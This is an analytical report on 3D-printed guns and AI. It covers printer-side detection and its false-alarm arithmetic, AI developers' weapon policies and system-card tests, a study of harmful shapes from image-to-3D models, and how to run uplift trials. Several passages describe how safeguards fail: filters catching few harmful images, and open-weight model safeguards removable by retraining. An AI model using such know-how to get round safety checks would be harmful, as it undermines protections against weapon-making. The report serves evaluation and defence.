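Detection software can compare a print job with a library of known gun designs, much as photo-editing programs and copiers recognise banknotes. It can instead classify the shape itself, using a model trained on many examples to recognise features that gun parts tend to share. Either kind of software could run in the slicer, in the printer's built-in software or on a company's servers.

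The banknote comparison makes the problem look easier than it is. Central banks put a special pattern on their notes so that machines can detect them, and nobody else needs to print that pattern. Designers of printed guns don't want to make their designs easy to detect, and many gun parts look like ordinary objects such as pipes and hooks.

Companies that sell the technology are confident in it. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio firm that makes software for searching three-dimensional shapes, calls the method "mature" and "ready to be applied to this problem". That may be true for searching an engineering company's catalogue for similar shapes, where an employee can ignore a bad match, but a printer has to act on every match.

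The trade publication All3DP investigated a detection product that several bills cite and found only a 2024 press release about it. Neither state's law sets an accuracy requirement, so the working group and ASTM will have to start with testing.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, because very few print jobs are gun parts. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million print jobs are gun parts, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would flag 90 gun parts and about 100,000 harmless objects, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

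These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true share of gun parts, but they show which kind of accuracy matters most:

| Gun parts caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

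Cutting false alarms a thousandfold would greatly raise the share of flags that are correct, though about half would still be wrong. Catching every gun part would barely change that share.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a printer flags a job. Neither law requires a printer to report a refused job to the police. If the printer only refuses, a hobbyist who prints two things a week would lose about one harmless job a year at the 1% rate, which is annoying but tolerable. But someone who makes pipe fittings for a living might have jobs refused constantly. If every flag went to the police, officers would have to look into more than 1,000 innocent people for each gunmaker.

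Comparing files with known ones should produce far fewer false alarms than classification, because a close match with a particular gun frame is rarely a coincidence, but the detector can detect only designs already in its library.

### What new designs do to detection

New York's law authorises the state to keep a library of gun files and to add new ones, including scans of seized guns. A new design would usually reach the library only after somebody has published it or police have recovered a gun made from it. That delay matters little for a popular design that thousands of people may use for years, but a design that an AI model generated for one person might never reach the library.

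Veilleux-Lepage points out that a fixed library is already hard to keep current, because human designers constantly release modified versions of older guns. He suggests machine learning, since a trained classifier can recognise parts that were not in its training data. AI would then be used both to design gun parts and to block their printing. But a classifier flexible enough to recognise unfamiliar gun parts will also flag more unfamiliar hooks and brackets, and the base-rate example shows how damaging such false alarms are.

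New designs may be less novel than they sound. The WASP closely resembled the Liberator, so software that looks for similar shapes might have caught it. Most people who print guns still use well-known files such as the FGC-9's, so comparing designs with known files would address much of today's problem. This approach would become less useful if AI systems could reliably produce working designs for beginners.

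### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue that blocking can help even if it is imperfect. In *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, Barros Farrar says they are betting that most would-be gunmakers will give up if the easy option disappears. This argument is most convincing for young people, who have few other ways to get a gun and may be acting on impulse. Everytown mentions an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. Groups representing California's police chiefs, doctors and teachers were among those that backed the bill.

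Alvin Bragg, Manhattan's district attorney, said that the New York law "could be a complete game changer", according to ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026). Students Demand Action, a gun-control group, cites a poll in which 74% of New Yorkers supported blocking software in printers. But those supporters may not know how often the software would fail.

The printing industry's best objection is that manufacturers would have to judge a part's purpose from its shape alone. Stevenson says that weapon parts often have the same shape as harmless ones. Smaller firms would also struggle to pay for the software, and a company that sells worldwide might face different rules in every market. The Association of 3D Printing nonetheless supports both states' measures, but its support is weak evidence that the technology is ready, because its chairman, Bill Decker,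 told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work" and called the effort "more of a political statement than anything else".

Security expert Bruce Schneier compares printer blocking to the software that is supposed to stop people from copying films and music. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), he sympathises with the goal but argues that trying to prevent a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing "just won't work".

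Civil liberties groups worry more about what happens if printer-blocking does work. Every print would have to pass inspection, and if a company ran the checks on its own servers, owners would lose control of their files for unreleased products and private projects. EFF warns that governments could later block protest symbols, or the whistles that Americans have printed to warn their neighbours about immigration raids. It adds that a company has little reason to correct its mistakes if its customers can't easily switch to another printer.

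The history of office printers gives this warning some support. To combat counterfeiting, manufacturers for years hid tiny yellow dots identifying the machine on every printed page. The public learned of them only in 2004, and they are believed to have helped investigators identify Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor who leaked classified information to the media. Veilleux-Lepage cites the case in favour of putting similar marks on printed objects, so that police could trace a gun to its printer. Unlike blocking, marks never stop a harmless job. But they would identify everyone's prints, and the Winner case shows how a tool built to catch one kind of crime can be used for another purpose.

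Schools and libraries are the easiest places to introduce printer blocking. Veilleux-Lepage suggests that they could voluntarily turn it on for the machines they share with the public. Staff could overrule a false alarm on the spot, and users already accept that somebody may see what they print. A trial there would also measure the error rates that New York's working group needs.

Gun-rights groups object to the goal itself. John Commerford of the NRA calls homemade guns a "time-honored American tradition" and says that such measures restrict only people who obey the law. His second point is stronger where making a gun at home is legal, as it is in most states, because printer blocking would stop lawful makers along with everyone else. It is weaker in New York and California, which already prohibit most people from printing guns. Blocking there would mainly enforce an existing ban, so its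 legal future may depend on whether the courts let those bans stand. O'Connor's ruling doesn't bind courts in either state, but challengers there can use it as an argument.

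## What do AI developers' safeguards and safety tests cover?

The largest AI developers prohibit using their models to make weapons, including guns. But they reserve their most demanding tests for a few possible catastrophes, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Those tests don't cover printed guns, armed drones or restricted parts, so the main protections against these are the usage rules and the models' general training to refuse harmful requests. Commercial services that turn pictures into three-dimensional shapes seem to check for even less.

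### What users may not do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The rule covers guns because they are conventional weapons, though it doesn't name them, as the prosecutors complained in December.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans designing, producing, modifying or testing weapons, and it mentions retrofitted hardware, putting weapons on drones, and getting around export controls on weapons. An earlier Anthropic policy had a more general ban on weapons and other systems meant to injure or kill people. The newer, more detailed wording fits desktop fabrication better, because someone who adapts a consumer drone or alters a legal part may not think of it as making a weapon.

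Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits content that facilitates violence or gives instructions for making or getting illegal or regulated goods, but it does not mention weapons. Google's separate guidelines for its Gemini app say the app should not produce "guides for building weapons".

In most American states a person may legally make a gun at home, but OpenAI and Anthropic ban using their AI for this work whether or not it is legal. The exceptions are mainly for institutions. OpenAI can approve partners case by case, and Anthropic can agree to different terms with some government customers. Google may also make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm.

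Anthropic also has rules for customers who connect its models to dangerous machinery, such as a workshop that lets Claude run a large milling machine. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and the machine's own controller must enforce limits on things like speed and force. The rules don't apply if a qualified person reviews the model's tool movements before the machine runs them. The rules are meant to prevent injuries, so a workshop could follow them and still make gun parts.

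A company can warn, restrict or ban a user who breaks its rules, but it first has to notice the violation. This is difficult when a request for a weapon part looks like ordinary engineering.

### Which dangers the companies track

Usage policies cover everything from spam to nuclear weapons. For the worst dangers, developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they will look for in a new model and the protections they will add if they find them.

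OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the same areas as in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses novel biological and chemical weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, which means an AI system acting against its developer's intentions. Neither company tracks conventional weapons or fabrication as a danger of this kind.

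The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks on a comparable scale. Those might include a model helping thousands of people build armed drones, but probably not one helping a few people finish a gun.

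The European code covers nuclear weapons, so it applies to some of the restricted parts that worry arms-control specialists. OpenAI bans work on nuclear weapons but doesn't include them among its framework's tracked categories. A part for uranium enrichment equipment could therefore get more attention under the code than under OpenAI's framework.

A company has to do much more about the dangers it tracks. In September, OpenAI concluded that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated it more strictly, monitored its work and strengthened the safeguards against harmful cyber activity. The framework has no threshold for gun-making, so OpenAI cannot make a comparable finding about it.

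### What the 2026 system cards test

A system card is a report that a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It is more than 200 pages long, but none of its section headings concerns weapon design, drones or manufacturing.

The card deals with biological and chemical weapons in detail. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that this model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It therefore keeps extra biological safeguards on Fable, the version open to everyone, and gives Mythos only to vetted users.

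Outside companies also tested Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. One spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to defeat them, and another ran more than 6,700 prompts.

Conventional weapons may come up in the card's broader test of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model avoided helping with 94.67% of the requests without product instructions and 99.53% in Anthropic's consumer app, which adds safety instructions. It scored lower than an earlier model, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. These averages across all 16 areas don't show how the model responds to requests for help with gun parts.

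Anthropic tested how well its models do computer-aided design, a skill that matters for fabrication, but the card records no matching test of how people might misuse it. On BenchCAD, the model saw pictures of a part from several angles and wrote a program to rebuild it. The score measures how much the rebuilt part overlaps with the original, and 1 is a perfect match. Fable 5.1 scored 0.437 without tools and 0.843 with them, a large improvement on the 0.675 that its predecessor, Fable 5, scored with tools.

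OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests of difficult conversations about violence, in which the user's intention becomes clear only over several messages. It also covers requests for AI agents to help plan violent attacks, and attempts to trick the model into helping with biological, violent or cyber requests. These tests are useful for assessing how the model responds when a user shows signs of wanting to hurt someone, but less informative about how it responds when a user asks why a printed part keeps cracking and never mentions what the part is for.

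The general pattern holds for newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and made substantial progress on robotics tests. The strong safeguards it describes are for cybersecurity and biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists familiar main safety headings from the new system card: biological threats, autonomy, cyber, harmful requests and the safety of AI agents.

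| Activity | Usage rules | Tracked as a possible catastrophe? | Testing in the 2026 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI and Anthropic ban them by name | Yes, by both companies and the EU code | Dedicated tests |
| Guns and other conventional weapons | OpenAI and Anthropic ban work on them; Google's app guidelines rule out weapon-building guides | No | Broad tests of harmful or violent requests |
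| Armed drones | Anthropic names them; OpenAI's rule on conventional weapons covers them | No | No section of Anthropic's September card |
| Evading export controls | Anthropic bans it for weapons | No | No section of Anthropic's September card |
| Ordinary design and fabrication | Allowed; Anthropic sets conditions for dangerous machinery | No | Anthropic scores computer-aided design as a skill |

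### Why mass-casualty weapons come first

OpenAI's framework has five criteria for tracking a danger: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. An engineered disease could meet all five. AI help with printed guns is plausible and measurable, but one gun can't kill on the scale of an epidemic, and free designs and advice were available before chatbots. Although killings can't be undone, printed guns have spread over years, which gave police and lawmakers time to respond.

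Another reason is the difference in the expertise required. Anthropic describes rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing new biological and chemical weapons, so a model that replaced those experts would remove the main barrier. Making a printed gun also takes skill, but that skill is less rare.

Strict filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic accepts that Fable's cyber safeguards stop some harmless requests, and it lets professionals apply for fewer restrictions. A filter for gun parts would also block requests for ordinary hardware, which far more people need, and most of them have no institution to vouch for them.

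The main reply is that frequent smaller harms add up. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. That averages 100 deaths a year. If AI help with guns led to 100 extra killings a year, the average toll would be the same, although no single event would look like a catastrophe. The prosecutors who wrote to AI companies in December were concerned with these smaller harms.

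The arithmetic leaves out that a society can change its laws in response to a harm that happens every month, but may get no second chance after a pandemic. This is a good reason to spend more on preventing a pandemic, but not a reason to spend nothing on finding out whether the smaller harm is growing.

The reply also depends on evidence that AI adds to the number of guns or killings, and so far there is very little. This is hard to settle under OpenAI's criteria, because the company tracks a danger only if it is measurable and new, and without tests nobody can tell whether a model now gives gunmakers something new. A modest test for conventional weapons would help even if it found no effect, because developers could compare later models with that result. It would not need the same safeguards as biology.

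### Harmful shapes from pictures

The most direct test of AI design tools with dangerous objects was done outside the large chatbot companies. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) examined six image-to-3D models, of which four were open models that anyone can download and two were commercial services.

The researchers chose three groups of objects that many countries restrict: objects that are dangerous because of their shape, such as knuckle dusters; components that could serve as templates, including gun parts and tools for break-ins or card fraud; and replicas that could pass for real guns. They left out anything whose danger depends on hidden mechanisms, electronics or chemistry, because a picture doesn't show those.

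The dataset contained 114 collected images and altered versions of them, 1,057 in total. Two AI models compared each generated shape with the original picture and scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it kept the features that make the object dangerous. A score of 3 meant that the overall shape and proportions were right but the fine details were smoothed over or imprecise.

On the unaltered images, the six models' average scores ranged from 2.86 to 3.36, so typical results were recognisable but not precise. Components scored somewhat lower than simpler weapons because they need accurate small features. The paper's headline range of 3.12 to 3.66 is higher because it uses the higher of the two AI scores for each shape.

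AI scoring could be unreliable, so five people also rated each of 240 shapes from two of the models. Their ratings broadly agreed with the AI scores on which shapes were better, but the correlation was only moderate. The raters agreed well with one another on the weaker model's shapes and less well on the stronger model's, which varied less in quality.

Finally, the researchers printed ten objects in ordinary plastic on a consumer machine and checked their size, fit, strength and appearance. The prints were generally close to the intended dimensions. Some could injure a person or be mistaken for a real weapon in poor light, while others were too weak for their normal use. For legal and ethical reasons, the team only measured the most restricted parts. It destroyed all the prints afterwards and released no printable files.

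The commercial services flagged only three requests, or 0.28%. Some of the images showed toy and science-fiction guns, which a service might reasonably allow. Even if those are excluded and all three flags concerned the remaining 759 images, the rate would be only 0.4%.

### Three places to put a filter

Liu and colleagues tried three safeguards for a service that generates shapes from pictures: checking the picture before generating a shape, changing the model so that it won't produce certain shapes, and checking the finished shape.

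Four existing image filters caught between 0% and 27.3% of the harmful pictures. Developers had built them mainly to find pornography and other offensive images, not clean product photographs of weapon parts. A filter that the researchers trained for this task caught 87%, but it also wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless lookalikes.

Researchers also retrained some models to return a plain cube whenever the input picture showed a harmful object. This worked reasonably well on one type of model, although the quality of harmless shapes collapsed early in training before recovering. On another type, the training either had no effect or broke harmless shapes into fragments. A developer therefore can't simply copy the method from one model to another.

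Checking the finished shape was also difficult. The best detector overall was right about only 67.3% of harmless lookalikes, while a simpler statistical method was right about 87.6%. Such detectors examine only the outline, and a realistic toy can have nearly the same outline as a real pistol.

Combining the three approaches worked much better on one of the open models:

| Safeguards in place | Harmful shapes that still got through | Harmless requests blocked |
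|---|---|---|
| Trained image filter | About 30% | About 4% |
| Image filter and retrained model | Below 5% | About 11% |
| Image filter, retrained model and check on the finished shape | Below 1% | About 11% |

The paper gives the same rounded false-alarm rate with and without the final check, so the table doesn't show whether that check adds false alarms. Where retraining was impractical, the two filters alone let about 6% of harmful shapes through.

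An 11% false-alarm rate would cause the same problem as in printer blocking. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the full set of safeguards would stop nearly all the harmful requests but block about 1,100 harmless ones for each harmful one. The false-alarm rate in real use could be higher or lower, depending on how often ordinary customers ask for things that resemble weapons. A company could refuse fewer harmless requests by sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer, but the reviewer would have to look through customers' private designs.

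### What the shape study leaves open

The researchers measured the prints' shape, but an accurate shape doesn't guarantee that a part works. The study covered ten prints from one machine, which the team chose from the highest-scoring results of one commercial model. The prints therefore show what is possible with the best outputs, but not how often a typical output would work. Faruqi and colleagues found flaws in most of the harmless objects they copied.

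The study also doesn't measure uplift, because it had no comparison group of people using other resources. Many of these shapes are already online. The researchers searched three public file-sharing sites for 83 of their objects and found something broadly similar for 71 (about 86%), including exact matches for 35 (about 42%), and no match for the other 12.

Liu and colleagues argue that image-to-3D models fill this gap, since they can copy whatever is in a picture without anyone having uploaded a file. This advantage matters more for some objects than others. An exact copy adds little for someone who wants a blunt weapon, since any version will do, but it matters more for a component that must fit one particular object. The models were least precise on those components, although a few of the prints did fit.

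The low flag rate is therefore better evidence about the services' filters than about the danger to the public. It shows that in early 2026 the two companies were hardly checking for such objects. The researchers notified both companies in January and had received no reply when they submitted the paper. Either service may have added checks since then.

### What hosted safeguards can still do

A company that runs a model on its own computers can inspect requests, refuse to answer and close accounts. These controls do not apply once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, which is a trained model that its developer has published. Safeguards trained into the model come with the download, but a capable user can remove them by retraining it.

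In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best open model scored 3.30 for keeping dangerous features and the leading commercial service scored 3.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even if the commercial service refused every harmful request, a determined user could get almost the same shape from the open model. Refusals would mainly stop people who didn't know about the open model or couldn't set it up.

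The gap can be larger for other tasks, but conventional software can close it, as it did for the mid-sized open model in the MillBill tests. The effect of a hosted safeguard therefore depends on what the user could do with the other tools available, including those without AI.

A usage policy at OpenAI or Anthropic has no effect on purpose-built systems such as Defense Distributed's GatGPT, though a government might regulate such a service directly. Stricter rules at the large developers could even send more users to GatGPT.

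Refusals by hosted models are still worthwhile because they might stop the same people as printer blocking, such as teenagers and casual makers. These people are the most likely to start with a familiar chatbot, and they may gain the most from its help with troubleshooting.

A hosted service also keeps records, so the company can notice when requests that look harmless individually would together help someone make a gun. If a refusal pushes the user to a private model, the company loses this information. But it can't reasonably keep helping someone it suspects of making a weapon just to monitor them, so it has to accept some of that loss.

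Vetted access could reduce the burden of safeguards on lawful users. Anthropic already lets cybersecurity and life-science professionals apply for looser safeguards. A similar programme for licensed gunsmiths or aerospace engineers would let a company keep stricter safeguards for everyone else, provided the company changed its ban on weapons work to allow theirs. It would not help a hobbyist who needs a harmless part that looks suspicious.

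When a user has a private model and a finished design file, only a manufacturing service reviewing the order or a printer checking the job can still intervene. Those checks apply regardless of which model produced the file. They don't cover advice on finishing or repairing a part, which a private model can give without sending anything to a machine.

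## How can AI help and fabrication be tested together?

AI developers and engineers test their models and machines separately, but someone making a part at home may use both. A combined test measures AI help and access to fabrication together, through to a finished object. The most informative version would randomly give people AI, a machine, both or neither, and ask everyone to make the same harmless part. The main published trials of AI help with physical work gave all participants the equipment, so they show what AI adds for people who already have a machine, but not how much the benefit of one depends on having the other.

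### Why separate tests can mislead

Suppose a project has four stages, A to D, and fails if any one of them fails. Its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P(success) = A × B × C × D

Each letter is the share of people who complete that stage, out of those who completed the stages before it. In this invented example, AI help improves stage B and a machine improves stage D:

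| | A | B | C | D | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| AI help | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8.1% |
| Machine | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 13.5% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 24.3% |

A test of AI alone would show a gain of 3.6 percentage points, and a test of the machine alone would show a gain of 9 points. The gain from having both is 19.8 points, which is more than the 12.6 points from adding the two results. Neither resource makes the other work better, but AI help brings more people to stage D, where they can benefit from the machine.

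By the same arithmetic, large improvements at some stages can add little when another stage is very likely to fail. If the chance of success at stage D were 0.01, the project would succeed 0.2% of the time. Raising both B and C from 0.5 to 0.9 would more than triple that figure, but only to 0.7%. A person who can't obtain a regulated material is in this position, however good the design is.

A small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how pass rates multiply across the stages of a task. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Without AI, four of the five passed the first day, one of those four passed the second, and that person also passed the third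 (4/5 × 1/4 × 1/1 = 1/5). With AI, all five passed the first day, and three passed both the second and the third (5/5 × 3/5 × 3/3 = 3/5). A test of the first day alone would have found little difference between the groups.

The chance of success at each stage also has to be measured among the people who reached that stage. If AI helps weaker participants complete stage B, the success rate at stage C may fall because the people attempting it are less able on average. An evaluator who tests stage C separately and gives everyone a perfect part to start with would miss this effect.

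AI safety researchers have found a related problem with software. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that people can misuse AI systems in combination even when each is safe on its own.

### A trial with four groups

In a four-group trial, chance decides who gets which resources, so the groups should otherwise be similar. Suppose these shares of each group finished a working part (the numbers are again invented):

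| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without a machine | 2% | 5% |
| With a machine | 10% | 30% |

The interaction is the part of the combined gain that the separate gains don't account for:

Interaction = both − AI only − machine only + neither

The interaction here is 30 − 5 − 10 + 2 = 17 percentage points. Separate studies would have found gains of 3 points from AI and 8 from the machine, or 11 in total, while people with both gained 28.

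Most of those 17 points arise because the chances of success at each stage multiply. AI alone multiplies the success rate by 2.5 and the machine alone by five. If they helped with different stages and had no effect on each other, 25% of people with both would succeed (2% × 2.5 × 5). The remaining 5 points would suggest that the two work better together, perhaps because a chatbot can help diagnose failed prints only for someone who has the machine. All 17 points matter for estimating the danger, but knowing how much of the gain comes from this kind of troubleshooting helps in deciding what to restrict.

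The interaction can also be negative. If a printer automates the set-up that a chatbot would explain, either one may solve the problem, and having both would be hardly better than having one.

For the millions of people who already own a printer, the uplift from AI is the table's rise from 10% to 30%. A developer that tested its model only on people without machines would see a rise from 2% to 5%, and could wrongly conclude that the model makes little difference to anyone.

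Everyone in the trial should have the internet (without AI), hand tools, the same materials and the same safety training. If people can already download finished designs for the dangerous object, the trial should supply a finished design for the harmless one. Otherwise the trial would overstate AI's help by counting design work that nobody needs to do.

### What trials of hands-on work have found

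The largest is the eight-week biology trial with 153 novices, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. According to Hong and colleagues, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants chose their own supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

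The AI group could use the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left in the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial tested the models' abilities rather than their safeguards.

AI did not raise the completion rate for the core sequence of tasks, which only nine people finished, but the results for single tasks were more favourable. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong ingredients for a later task, which few people in either group completed. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a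 plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a small harm to a large benefit.

AI seems to have helped with the cell-growing task, but almost nobody got past another stage, so a researcher who tested only cell growing would have been much more worried than one who tested the whole sequence. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it treated the tasks as separate exercises, so even the people who completed the sequence hadn't shown that they could run such a project alone.

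Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is closer to fabrication because it involved unfamiliar hardware. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and asked each team to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet. The Claude team completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the four programming tasks that both completed, the Claude team took 181 minutes and the other team took 361. The Claude team's biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot, where information online had misled the other team. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself.

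The trial is weak evidence about the size of the effect because it essentially compared one team with another. The organisers also gave the team without Claude a hint after watching it struggle, which probably narrowed the gap. On the other hand, all eight participants used Claude every day at work. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference would probably be smaller for people less used to AI, because they would get less out of it and be less disoriented without it.

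Two studies from September 2026 deal with repair. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), an AI agent talked 20 people through a physical repair whose steps depended on what they found, and 19 finished. The study compared this with an online version of the same task, which everyone completed. It therefore shows that people can carry out a physical repair by following an AI system's instructions, but not whether a good manual would have worked as well.

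*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) examined how well people could act on requests to help a failed robot. Experts succeeded in 76.2% of 365 attempts and novices in 47.9% of 937. The gap was widest in hardware repair, where an expert's odds of success on the same request were almost 13 times a novice's. This suggests that clear instructions don't make a novice as capable as an expert. However, the difference between experts and novices was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each person's overall success rate instead of individual attempts. Evaluators should therefore compare results by person, because ten attempts by one person provide less information than one attempt each by ten people.

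None of these studies had people make a part. All of them gave participants the equipment, so they correspond to the lower row of the four-group table, where everybody has a machine. Tests of written plans correspond roughly to the upper row. In Amazon's study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, non-experts wrote attack plans and specialists graded them. Plans written with AI were sometimes rated as highly as an expert's instructions would be, but the study confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. Nobody carried out a plan, so the grades estimate what would have happened. Together, these studies can't replace a four-group trial, because they used different tasks, people and models.

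### Choosing a harmless task

Because asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, evaluators use a proxy task, a harmless task chosen to demand the same skills. For fabrication, this might be making a latch, a hand pump or a clockwork timer. The proxy should resemble the dangerous object in how precisely its parts must fit, how much finishing they need, how easily a beginner can see a fault and how serious a mistake is. It doesn't need to look like the dangerous object or share any of its parts.

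People who work lawfully with the controlled item could judge the match by rating the difficulty of each stage for both objects. No one on the trial's staff would have to make the dangerous one. If the experts disagreed widely, the evaluators would need a different task or several tasks.

Romero-Severson's team proposes five criteria for a good proxy. In order of importance, it should be:

- safe, even when a beginner makes a likely mistake;
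- resolving, meaning that very few people can complete it without AI;
- representative of what a particular kind of attacker would have to do;
- segmented, so that people who fail one part can still attempt the next;
- objective, with results that don't depend on an observer's opinion.

Choosing the right level of difficulty is hard. The Los Alamos task was too easy, since most people without AI eventually completed it, although staff helped those who got stuck. Active Site's task was too hard. Its planners expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but far fewer did in both groups. A combined trial would therefore need a pilot with people from the same population. If the task proves too easy, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest adding constraints such as less time or incomplete supplies.

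Even a well-matched proxy can't measure whether someone wants to make a weapon, can get the regulated parts or will avoid detection. It also makes testing too easy, because participants can retry a faulty latch without the risk of injury or of attracting attention that comes with testing a faulty weapon. A trial could partly correct for this by limiting how many times participants may test their part.

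Practitioners share these doubts. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One, who was working on cybersecurity, worried about the laboratory set-up: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another pointed out that a trial has to pick one route to the harmful result, so finding no uplift on that route is little evidence about the others.

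This objection limits what a trial can prove, but a trial is still useful because the other ways to judge the danger, benchmarks and demonstrations, are usually even further from what a beginner does in a workshop. An inconvenient finding would be harder to dismiss if the trial used several proxies and experts were asked beforehand what each possible result would imply.

### Scoring, skill and time

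Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. A trial can still keep the people who score the results from knowing which group each result came from. At Active Site, two couriers with no role in the assessment collected samples labelled with random codes, and staff mixed the samples from both groups before testing them.

A study could keep assessors from knowing who had AI, but not who had a printer, because the layers in a printed object are often visible. The best solution is to fix the pass marks in advance and measure the size, strength and movement of every part with instruments.

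The score should depend on the finished object. After a second attempt at Los Alamos, four people with AI and three without had completed all the steps, but chemical analysis did not detect the intended product in one sample from each group. The makers' own opinions cannot replace such a check. When Faruqi and colleagues had beginners repair flawed 3D models, an independent researcher also judged every result.

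Evaluators should still record how far each person got, because they learn almost nothing from the people who fail if they count only finished objects. Active Site recorded this, which is how it found that its AI group had progressed further at nearly every step.

A trial should measure two kinds of skill before it assigns people to groups. The first is experience with workshops and machines. Amazon's study set a minimum and a maximum level of education for its non-experts in most of its domains, which makes it much clearer whom the results describe. A fabrication trial could do the same for beginners and run a separate comparison for skilled hobbyists, who are worth testing because they can supply others.

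The other is experience with AI. An employee of an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift at first but do much better after six months of practice. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training before the trial. That training may not have been enough, although the participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

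The time limit can change the result as well. At Los Alamos, 60% of the group with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with 20% of the group without it. After the second attempt, the figures were 80% and 60%, so the gap had narrowed from 40 percentage points to 20. A short trial may make faster learning look like an ability that other people lack. Speed matters for someone acting on impulse but much less for a group with months to spare. Recording when each person first produces a working part would let readers judge both speed and eventual success.

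### How many people, and at what cost

Trials need far more people to measure an interaction than to measure a single effect, because the calculation combines the uncertainty of four groups. With the invented rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, a trial with 100 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the 17-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter 0.5% level for new claims about AI, which would require about 170 people in each group. If the real interaction were only half as large, the trial would need about 350 people in each group even at the 5% level.

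Existing trials are much smaller. The studies that Paskov's interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants. Dividing that many people among four groups would give a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way, which is larger than the interaction.

The Active Site trial recruited enough people to detect the difference its planners expected, but success was so rare that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard, advises evaluators to state clearly what their trial can and can't show, given its size.

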